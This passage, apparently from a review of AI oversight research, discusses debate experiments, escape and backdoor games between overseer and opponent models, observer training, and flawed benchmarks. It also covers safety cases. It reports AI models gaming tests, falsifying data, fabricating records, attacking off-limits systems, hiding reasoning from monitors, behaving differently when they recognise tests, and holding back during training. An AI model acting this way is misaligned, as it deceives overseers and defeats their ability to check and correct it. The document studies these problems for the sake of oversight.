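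The second study gave judges more time and better tools. Its judges were 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer written by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to help. Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Those who had been promised $15 for every right answer showed the same tendency. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. For example, someone might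 find that one step in a legal argument was correct and become surer of a conclusion that depended on a different, mistaken step.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They were also right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answer may have brought able researchers' scores down towards the model's as well as bringing weaker researchers' scores up, although ten people are too few to establish this.

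Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. A simple explanation is that participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Such a pair does better than either member because each can answer some questions the other can't, but this advantage shrinks as the model becomes able to answer more of the questions that people can.

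The two studies tested simple forms of help, using non-experts and models that newer systems have long since surpassed, so they don't show that a full debate would fail or that specialists would defer as much. They do set the standard that an oversight method with human judges should beat a modern leading model that chooses its own answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no earlier published test that had met it.

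They also warn that judges can be biased without hearing any advice. An overseer assessing whether a capable system is aligned can guess that it would claim to be, even if its answer is hidden. The overseer may also work for an organisation that hopes to release the system.

### How the gap in ability affects oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied gaps in general ability rather than gaps created by withholding a text. They had language models play games in which an overseer, called the Guard, tries to stop or detect an opponent, called the Houdini.

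The experiments used four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a killer among the players. In Debate, the Guard judges which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for a fault that the Houdini has hidden in a program. In Wargames, the Guard tries to stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company. A third model narrates what happens and decides whether the system escaped.

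The researchers measured skill with Elo ratings, which chess players use. If the Guard's rating in a game is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, while a Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini has about a 9% chance. In each game, every model has separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. A 400-point gap there means that people would choose the higher-rated model's answer about 91% of the time. It therefore measures a large difference in how much people like the answers, and only indirectly a difference in intelligence.

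Engels and colleagues propose that skill at a game follows a curve with three parts. It is flat while a model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and becomes flat again once the model can't play any better. All three parts appeared in a simple counting game, where the most able models all found the winning strategy. For the oversight games, Engels and colleagues used the full curve or a simpler version, whichever fitted the results best. The slopes of the lines show whether extra ability helps the overseer or the opponent more.

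They then used the fitted lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes the gap between each overseer and the model it oversees smaller, but creates more opportunities to fail.

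The table shows this for a total gap of 400 points, where both sides' lines rise at the same rate. The overseer's head start is its advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability.

| Overseer's head start | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Nesting helps only if the game already favours the overseer. Otherwise, each extra step adds another contest that the overseer will probably lose. For the four actual games, Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result at a 400-point gap.

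| Game | Which side gains more from greater ability | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge, with little change for debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | The villagers | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | The model hiding the fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The overseer, with little change for the escaping system | 9.4% |

In Debate, a judge who guessed would be right half the time, while a player acting at random would almost never win the other games. Debate's estimate, though much higher than the others, therefore means that a judge gains very little from hearing much stronger debaters. Engels and colleagues point out that even a far better procedure may not be enough if it has to succeed repeatedly. One that works 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of working 100 times in a row.

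The figures are also extrapolations. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, an online summary of the work, lists models with general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points. No two models were 400 points apart, so the estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the strongest model tested. If either side's skill stopped rising, the estimates could be much too high or much too low.

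Some slopes may measure something other than skill at oversight. In Backdoor Code, more capable models did better mainly because more of their hidden faults worked. Among the faults that worked, those from more capable models were no harder to detect, and many would have been obvious to a person. Recchia and colleagues object that the questions in Debate stayed equally hard as the judges improved, so a more capable judge may have known the answer without learning anything from the debaters. A fairer test would use harder questions for more capable judges.

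The Houdinis were ordinary models told to play an adversary. Describing an escape to a narrator is easier than carrying one out, and a model told to deceive may do it less well than one with practice. The games show that an overseer's chance of success depends heavily on the task, so a result from one task can't be assumed to hold for another. The games' success rates don't estimate how often people could oversee a system that knew more than all of them.

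### Training a model to report on its own behaviour

Asking the system what it did would be simpler than arranging an opponent for it, if the system answered truthfully. But Wen and colleagues, among others, have found that models sometimes give misleading descriptions of their work. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) proposes adding an "observer", which answers questions about the assistant in the same conversation. The observer resembles the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined for the SmartVault. It is the same network as the assistant, so it can draw on the computation that produced the assistant's response. But developers reward the observer only for accuracy, and the assistant doesn't see the observer's answers.

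The researchers trained an observer on Qwen3.6-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, in two stages:

1. **Learning from examples.** In half the examples, the observer sees a request and answers a question about how the assistant will respond. In the other half, the assistant has received a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer has to explain its response without seeing the instruction. Another language model wrote the questions and answers after reading the assistant's responses.
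2. **Reinforcement learning.** The observer now reasons before answering. It predicts how likely the assistant is to behave in a certain way after a specific change to the request, and receives more reward the closer it comes to the actual frequency. It also picks out a feature of the assistant's next response from a list that includes features of other models' responses.

Further training during both stages kept the assistant close to its original behaviour. The researchers then tested the observer on kinds of misconduct it had not been trained to detect. The assistant might change an ethical judgement to please the user, give a false answer to a question linked to something dangerous, propose cheating on a coding test, claim to have run code it never ran, or let its values influence a numerical estimate.

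Each method's score is the chance that it rates a random case of misconduct as more suspicious than a random innocent case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| The observer | 0.907 |
| The same training, applied to the assistant | 0.877 |
| General honesty training for the assistant | 0.864 |
| A more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
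| A model trained to interpret the assistant's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |

The observer did best when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, the second stage of training raised its score from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as a larger model achieved by reading the transcript. Training the observer also made the assistant easier to oversee by other methods. For example, asking the new assistant directly scored 0.892, although the researchers could not establish why.

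To test whether sharing a network mattered, they trained two larger models on the same examples. These scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that access to the assistant's own computation helps. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, however. A model that read the transcript without this training scored 0.828, so the training may have suited the two larger models badly.

A score of 0.907 can still mean many false alarms. If the ratings for innocent and guilty cases form two bell curves of equal width, an overseer who accepts false alarms in 5% of innocent cases would catch about 59% of misconduct. If one transcript in 1,000 contains misconduct, the overseer would get about 85 false alarms for every case of misconduct caught. The observer could help an overseer decide which transcripts to examine, but its verdict alone would be weak evidence of guilt.

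The experiment shows that training can improve a model's reports about behaviour that someone can check. It does not establish that the observer would reveal facts that nobody else could discover. Every training question can be answered from the assistant's responses, so an observer that only predicts visible behaviour could do as well in training as one that reports what the assistant has computed. The researchers say they can't tell which of these the observer learned to do. As in the missing diamond problem, nobody can label the examples that would distinguish the two.

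The tests covered one model and only 40 cases of cheating on coding tasks. They included no transcripts with extended reasoning by the assistant and no model trained to pursue a hidden goal. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, found that reinforcement learning can widen the difference between how a model behaves when monitored and when unmonitored, at least when earlier training has given it goals that conflict with the rules it must follow. An observer inside such a model might detect the difference, but training that changed the assistant's goals could also affect the observer's honesty. The researchers behind the observer also advise against using the observer's reports to reward the assistant, because the assistant could then learn to evade the observer.

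## What assessments of working AI systems have shown

Researchers who test judges in a laboratory know the right answers in advance, but people who assess a new AI system often don't, because the most useful tests are close to the limit of what anyone can check. During 2026, several organisations re-examined their own tests or published results that they could not confidently interpret. Most of these accounts come from companies assessing their own products, or from outsiders who depended on those companies for access. Because unnoticed mistakes leave no record, these cases show some of the ways assessments go wrong, but not how often.

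### Tests with faulty answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have used since 2024 to show how well their models write software. Each problem comes from a real fault that programmers have since fixed. The model sees a description of the fault and the code as it was before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. OpenAI created the set from 1,699 candidate problems, each reviewed independently by three software engineers to filter out the flawed ones.

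OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 benchmark problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was that the hidden tests rejected correct programs. One set of tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Another checked the fixes for three faults when the description covered only one.

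Tests like these reject correct work, which makes them incomplete in the sense that theorists use for proofs. The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI's model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set, so a model that always wrote correct programs but could not guess the hidden requirements might score no more than 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. The audit was much less likely to find tests that accept wrong programs, because models usually pass problems with such tests and OpenAI examined only problems its model often failed.

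Some models had memorised the hidden requirements. OpenAI questioned one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. The problems come from public software projects, which AI developers also use as training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A model that remembers the original fix can supply the detail that the description leaves out, so passing the tests on a flawed problem may reflect memory more than skill.

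OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set of problems, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as suspect. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher judged 200 to be broken. In a separate review of the same 286, with five engineers per problem, the count was 249. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable problems at 15% to 24%.

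The best models had passed 80.3% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, or 587 of 731. If 249 problems are broken, only 482 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It may have done so because the tests were too lax, or by guessing an unstated requirement or finding the answer somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

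Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found as many errors in mathematics, although it has clearer answers than programming. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard questions. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

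Models' scores on FrontierMath rose after an audit corrected errors in the benchmark, but their ranking stayed broadly similar, according to a summary in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The faulty version was therefore still a reasonable guide to which model was better at mathematics. It was a worse guide to what each model could do, because a model lost marks for correctly solving a problem that its examiners had got wrong. Developers often need to know what a model can do when deciding which safeguards it requires.

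### When the result depends on what counts as cheating

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released the following month, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

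| How METR treats the attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three describe the same attempts by the same model. One reason to count cheating as failure is that a model that cheats hasn't shown it can do the task, though it might have managed without cheating. Someone worried about what a model could achieve by ignoring its instructions may want to count cheating as success. Leaving out these attempts avoids classifying them either way, but it removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR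 could reclassify only the cheating it had detected, so if it missed any, even the lowest estimate is too high.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, relying on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. This may well be correct, but it is not based on METR's own measurement. OpenAI also had the right to review the report and could have blocked conclusions that drew on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and it asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

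Assessors face a related difficulty when a decision depends on a threshold and the estimate is uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures show no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of its development work, and that external testing supported this. In November, the blogger thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* discussed a new METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The two findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different models, but the METR estimate is too uncertain to settle whether the true factor is above or below 2. Thezvi argues that Anthropic was too confident when it decided that its next model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold.

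### Models that recognise tests

In theory, a test reveals nothing about a misaligned system that can tell it is being tested. Assessors mostly estimate how often released models recognise tests by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and counting how often it mentions being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 9.6% in simulated programming work for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples from Apollo's own scenarios at a high setting for reasoning effort, and in 50.6% at the maximum.

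In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days for testing.

Knowing how often a model recognises tests isn't enough to correct the results. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of real cases but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests at random, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.5% of them and can double that figure to get the right answer. But a scenario that offers a strong temptation may also look more like a test. If the half it recognises includes every scenario in which it would have misbehaved, testers will see no misbehaviour, and doubling their figure will still give zero.

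In February, Apollo had gone further with Claude Opus 4.6 by declining to give any formal assessment, as Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records, even though it saw no flagrant misconduct in preliminary tests. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's report on the model, which explains that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Declining in this way at least prevents a clean test result from reassuring people more than it should.

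Recognition rates are hard to compare between assessments. Apollo found a rate of 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 in the scenarios it used for Astra. The news site Forkast reports a rate of 43% for a version of the same model in an earlier assessment.

It is also unclear whether recognising a test makes models behave better or worse. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at Apollo, described experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding awareness made it rarer. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous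 version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' results on an OpenAI test called Respecting Warnings with the models' behaviour in similar situations from real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. The models also mentioned far more often in the test that they were being tested.

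The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. Models respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly that they were supposed to, but in only 22.8% when they guessed that it was a malicious instruction they were supposed to resist. A new model could therefore score higher by guessing better, without behaving any differently in real use. Hsu and Arnesen could match test cases with real ones only approximately, and six models are too few to establish a general rule.

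Bad results can be as hard to interpret as good ones. The UK's AI Security Institute placed the model Astra in simulated hacking exercises, and OpenAI reports that it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out such access. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be a simulation. The attacks would be much weaker evidence of danger if Astra made them only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were not real, but the Institute had not yet established whether this was so.

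Anthropic also looks for awareness of being tested that a model doesn't put into words. An automated investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge model decides whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no information about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that, a reader can't tell whether to revise the other results up or down. The blogger thezvi, reviewing two other releases in *Gemini 4 Argon* and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that Google's and OpenAI's reports both describe more awareness of testing than in earlier models.

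### Written reasoning that reveals less

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was better aligned than Sol but that its monitorability had decreased. Monitorability is how well someone can predict a system's behaviour from what its monitors can read. To measure it, OpenAI gives the model a task and asks a second model, the monitor, a question about what the first model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The monitor may see only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both.

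Astra's chains of thought were often shorter than Sol's, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. In some tasks where a hint had shifted Astra's answers, the explanation in its written reasoning seemed unrelated to the hint. Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's, but monitors that could read everything did worse with Astra overall.

Astra could also control what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI tested this with harmless instructions, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought of similar length, Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model with this ability could tailor its reasoning to whoever reads it. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could lead it to write disproportionately little. In some cases, Astra tried to evade monitoring just because it knew about the monitoring, which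 Sol had not done. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly do a forbidden side task, a sensitive monitor with access to the whole record almost always detected it.

The loss of monitorability bears on OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned, because part of the evidence for the claim came from monitoring.

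| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during a very hard exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Received a flag for serious misconduct in simulated work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The last row comes from 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to its programming tool, which the company replayed with each model. A monitor judged each model's chain of thought and flagged Sol for serious misconduct 73 times and Astra 34 times. A monitor that was 47% as likely to catch Astra's misconduct as Sol's would have produced the same figures if the two models had misbehaved equally often. When OpenAI compared only the tasks where neither model mentioned being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. That comparison doesn't remove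 the problem, since a model that writes down less of its reasoning will also mention tests less often. Transformer, a publication about AI, says that Astra's measured awareness of tests may be lower than its true awareness for this reason.

The first three rows are stronger evidence because they concern what the models did. OpenAI created the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so it could not have trained the model on them. Together, the three rows make it unlikely that the improvement comes entirely from Astra writing less. Astra may still have behaved well because it recognised the tests, and the study by Hsu and Arnesen casts doubt on the figures for warnings in particular. On 9 September, six days after publishing the report, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

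When METR assessed Sol in June, it was somewhat reassured by the model's obvious faults. These faults suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones, partly because the company had not trained the model to make its reasoning look good. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra has fewer visible faults than Sol and is harder to monitor. Either better training or better concealment would produce this pattern. METR thought that telling them apart would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which outside assessors do not normally have before a release.

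OpenAI has since described another approach, in which AI agents with a large amount of computing power search for a model's failures. Infobae reports that these audits have found models using other people's credentials to complete a task, removing checks that were in their way and fabricating records without telling the user. Such a search can prove that a fault exists, but a search that finds nothing is only as reassuring as it was thorough. The UK's AI Security Institute found no sign of three Anthropic models sabotaging research in its tests, but it similarly cautioned that its method might not catch a sophisticated model that does so only when confident of success.

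### More work than experts can review

Even an honest system can produce work faster than people can check it. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the test's organisers had to pay expert mathematicians to grade AI-written proofs. The graders met for two days, whereas reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair. Some answers were borderline, so the final scores depended slightly on the graders' judgement.

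Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that authors acknowledged using AI in 25% of mathematics preprints (papers published before peer review) in August 2026, up from 4% in April. In 6%, they credited AI with a substantial part of the research. These figures depend on what authors chose to disclose, and they don't show whether AI-assisted papers contain more errors than others.

Mathematicians don't have to check a proof line by line if it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. In November 2026, thezvi mentioned a claim, which he had not yet examined, that someone had used Claude to obtain a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. If such a proof passes the computer's check, people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions. That is far less work than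 reading the proof, and it doesn't become harder as the proof gets longer. The theorems about debate are meant to do something similar for arguments that nobody can write in a formal language.

For software, tests take the place of a formal check, and making sure that the tests are right takes people a lot of effort. Three people reviewed each problem for SWE-bench Verified, about 5,100 reviews in all, yet at least 82 problems in the resulting set of 500 were flawed. A later audit of 138 problems required at least 828 reviews. Its reviewers knew where to look because they had a list of problems that a capable model had failed, which someone reviewing new code from an AI agent usually doesn't have.

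### AI systems as assessors

Because people cannot review so much, AI systems now do much of the assessment. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 tasks, one model imitated the tools Astra was using, GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether the results looked real, and an automated monitor flagged misconduct. Shown a real record and a simulated one, Sol mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Sol is older and less capable than Astra, and OpenAI has said, as Infobae reports, that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Sol's judgement is therefore weak evidence of what Astra would notice, as is the judgement of any overseer who knows less than the system being assessed.

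In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the AI agents and the researcher who supervised them found 200 broken problems, while the engineers found 249. The gap was widest for tests that accept incomplete work, which the engineers identified as the most common fault in 9.4% of all the problems and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI concludes that its AI-assisted review was conservative. For an overseer, flagging too few of these tests is more dangerous than flagging too many, because they let bad work through. Neither group reviewed the 445 problems that the automated filter had passed, so the comparison can't show what the filter missed.

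An assessor's errors can also look like differences between the models being assessed. When OpenAI investigated why Sol had scored lower than Astra on some measures of monitorability, it found that the monitor had misread Sol's reasoning. In one task, the monitor had lost track of whether a user gave approval before or after Sol ran some code. People found these errors by reading individual records, which they can do for a few surprising results but not for tens of thousands of ordinary ones. They are less likely to read the records behind a result they expected.

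Human review can also make things worse. When peralice's group tested Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt models to cheat, an automated grader marked some attempts as cheating. peralice skimmed these attempts and at first thought the grader was faulty, because the model's account of its work seemed honest. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it had reported.

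## From reliable judgements to a claim about the whole system

The decision to release an AI system depends on how it will behave in a particular use, including on tasks nobody has examined, so a developer needs more than accurate verdicts on the outputs someone has checked. A safety case is a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for such a use. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power.

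A safety case divides its main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. It also lists defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine a claim or its evidence. For example, failed escape attempts support the claim that a system can't get out of its sandbox (a closed computing environment), but an undiscovered fault in the sandbox would be a defeater.

### A safety case built on debate

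In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. They focus on the danger of sabotage, such as faked experimental data. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, on a task that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends out a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. A second copy of the system answers researchers' questions but can't run code, and it would need its own, similar safety case.

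Buhl and colleagues call the agent honest if its answers are correct. Their case needs five premises:

1. The debate game rewards correct answers.
2. Training has taught the agent to play the game well.
3. The agent did not hold back from strategies that training would have rewarded.
4. Its conduct stays good in use.
5. The errors it still makes are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

All five have to be true. If a reviewer gives each a 90% chance, the chance that all are true is 59% if they are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they are not. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

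### Whether the game rewards correct answers

The developer wouldn't need debate if they could compare the agent's answers with the truth. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with a process too large to run, in which the debaters expand every argument and counterargument and a simulated human judge decides every branch. They then have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this full process, and that the full process usually gives true answers.

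A proof can support the comparison between debate and the full process. Prover-estimator debate was still unpublished when Buhl and colleagues wrote, but theorems about it and its successor have since supplied much of the missing proof for questions with stable arguments. Obfuscated arguments would otherwise have been the main reason to doubt the comparison.

The evidence that the full process gives true answers is weaker. Researchers can hold trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where they know the answers, but judges may do worse in subjects where nobody can check them. Some truths may also have no step-by-step argument to support them. For example, an experienced researcher may sense which experiment is worth running without having such an argument.

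A more serious defeater is a false claim with a convincing argument. Suppose Alice argues that a company should adopt a training method because it is efficient and efficient methods save money. "Efficient" means "uses little memory" in the first sub-claim and "cheap overall" in the second. A judge who sees only one sub-claim will find it true. Cross-examination can expose this trick, but prover-estimator debate does not penalise it, and Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol will combine the two.

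### Whether training finds good play

A theorem about the best strategy is of little use if training never reaches it. If the agent's score levels off during training, the developer has evidence that training has settled, but possibly at mediocre play that small changes can't improve. When a game is small enough to list every strategy in a table, an algorithm can find the equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the game. But nobody could list every possible debate. The only direct trial of prover-estimator training, by Guan and Hou, did not produce good play in small models.

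Buhl and colleagues guess that the main obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the system does. Suppose a counterargument would win most debates, but the system uses it in only one debate in a million. In a training run of 100,000 debates, there is a 90% chance that the system never uses it, so training can't reward it. The system might avoid the counterargument to keep people from learning of it.

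The score would level off in this case too, so a plateau, the usual sign of successful training, can't show whether the system is playing well or holding back. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a guarantee against exploration hacking a major gap. They also mention gradient hacking, in which a system uses its knowledge of the training process to control how training changes it, but they assume that a slightly superhuman system could not do this.

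### Whether good conduct lasts

A system may meet situations in use that its training did not cover, or it may have behaved well only because it was in training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of the first kind. When staff began using a model built to work alone for long periods, it misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access while it wrote new tests and added safeguards.

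Buhl and colleagues would keep training the agent for as long as it is in use. Debates would judge each of its actions, and the developer would update the agent at short intervals with the same rewards as before. The agent's final paper would face a stricter check. A version of the model trained for this purpose would debate the paper several times, and the developer would use the paper only if it passed every time.

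The evidence for this premise is mostly practical. The developer has to show that updates are frequent enough, that they reach every copy of the agent, and that staff follow the procedure. Buhl and colleagues suggest regular external verification, because a company under pressure might skip steps. The premise would also fail if an agent could disable the updates or interfere with the reset. It could also fail if a series of papers made statements that were all true but slightly misleading, since debates about whether each statement is true would not catch the problem.

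### When a low error rate is enough

Even if the first four premises are true, the agent will make some mistakes. If it gets one decision in 10,000 wrong, it will make about 100 mistakes in a million decisions. If each wastes a few hours of computing time, the company can absorb the loss and correct the agent. If some are irreversible, the company needs to know much more than the average. The table assumes that mistakes are independent.

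| Share of mistakes that are irreversible disasters | Average number of disasters in a million decisions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | Almost 100% |
| One in 100 | 1 | 63% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

The risk would stay at 1% only if the agent caused a disaster in no more than one decision in 100 million. To establish this by testing, with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 300 million realistic tests without a disaster.

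A setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Buhl and colleagues take the idea from Christiano and give it a mathematical form. Let L be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions between updates, T the total number of decisions, and ε the error rate that remains after training. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the total loss is at most a constant times

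L × k × √T + L × ε × T

The first term is the loss from learning, which grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so its average per decision falls. The second is the loss from the remaining errors, whose average per decision does not fall. For a million decisions, with an update after each one and an error rate of one in 10,000, the terms are 1,000L and 100L. If L is £1,000 and we ignore the constant, the limit is £1.1 million, or £1.10 per decision, which may be worth paying. But if L is everything the company wants to protect, the limit is 1,100 times that amount, so it guarantees nothing.

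The sketch depends on the claim that sabotage needs many wrong actions. Suppose each 12-hour run contains 10,000 actions, so that the agent makes one mistake per run on average, and successful sabotage takes ten mistakes. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least ten in one run is about one in nine million. But an agent that makes no mistakes in nine runs and ten in the next has the same average error rate, so without independence, sabotage could succeed in one run in ten. Updates during the run could stop such a burst early, but only if the debates reveal the mistakes.

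Buhl and colleagues accept that the argument fails in high-stakes settings and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably operate in them. They suggest having the agent propose many actions and debating them before it carries any out, so that some errors are corrected before they cause harm. They also think it plausible that human judges make fewer errors about severe harms than about minor ones, which would make the remaining errors less dangerous. They are far from confident in either idea. The low-stakes case may be valuable because it could, for example, help a company use an early system, under careful restrictions, for the research needed to make later systems safe.

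### What OpenAI would require before training continues

A system can also do harm during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases a goal to build towards, and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of ability brings new behaviour.

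The documents would cover how training shapes the model, how the sandbox contains it and how it is monitored. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and stop the run if it passes set limits. They should also attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model and keep records that nobody can alter. The guidelines it describes cover only reinforcement learning, so using the finished model inside or outside the company would need its own case.

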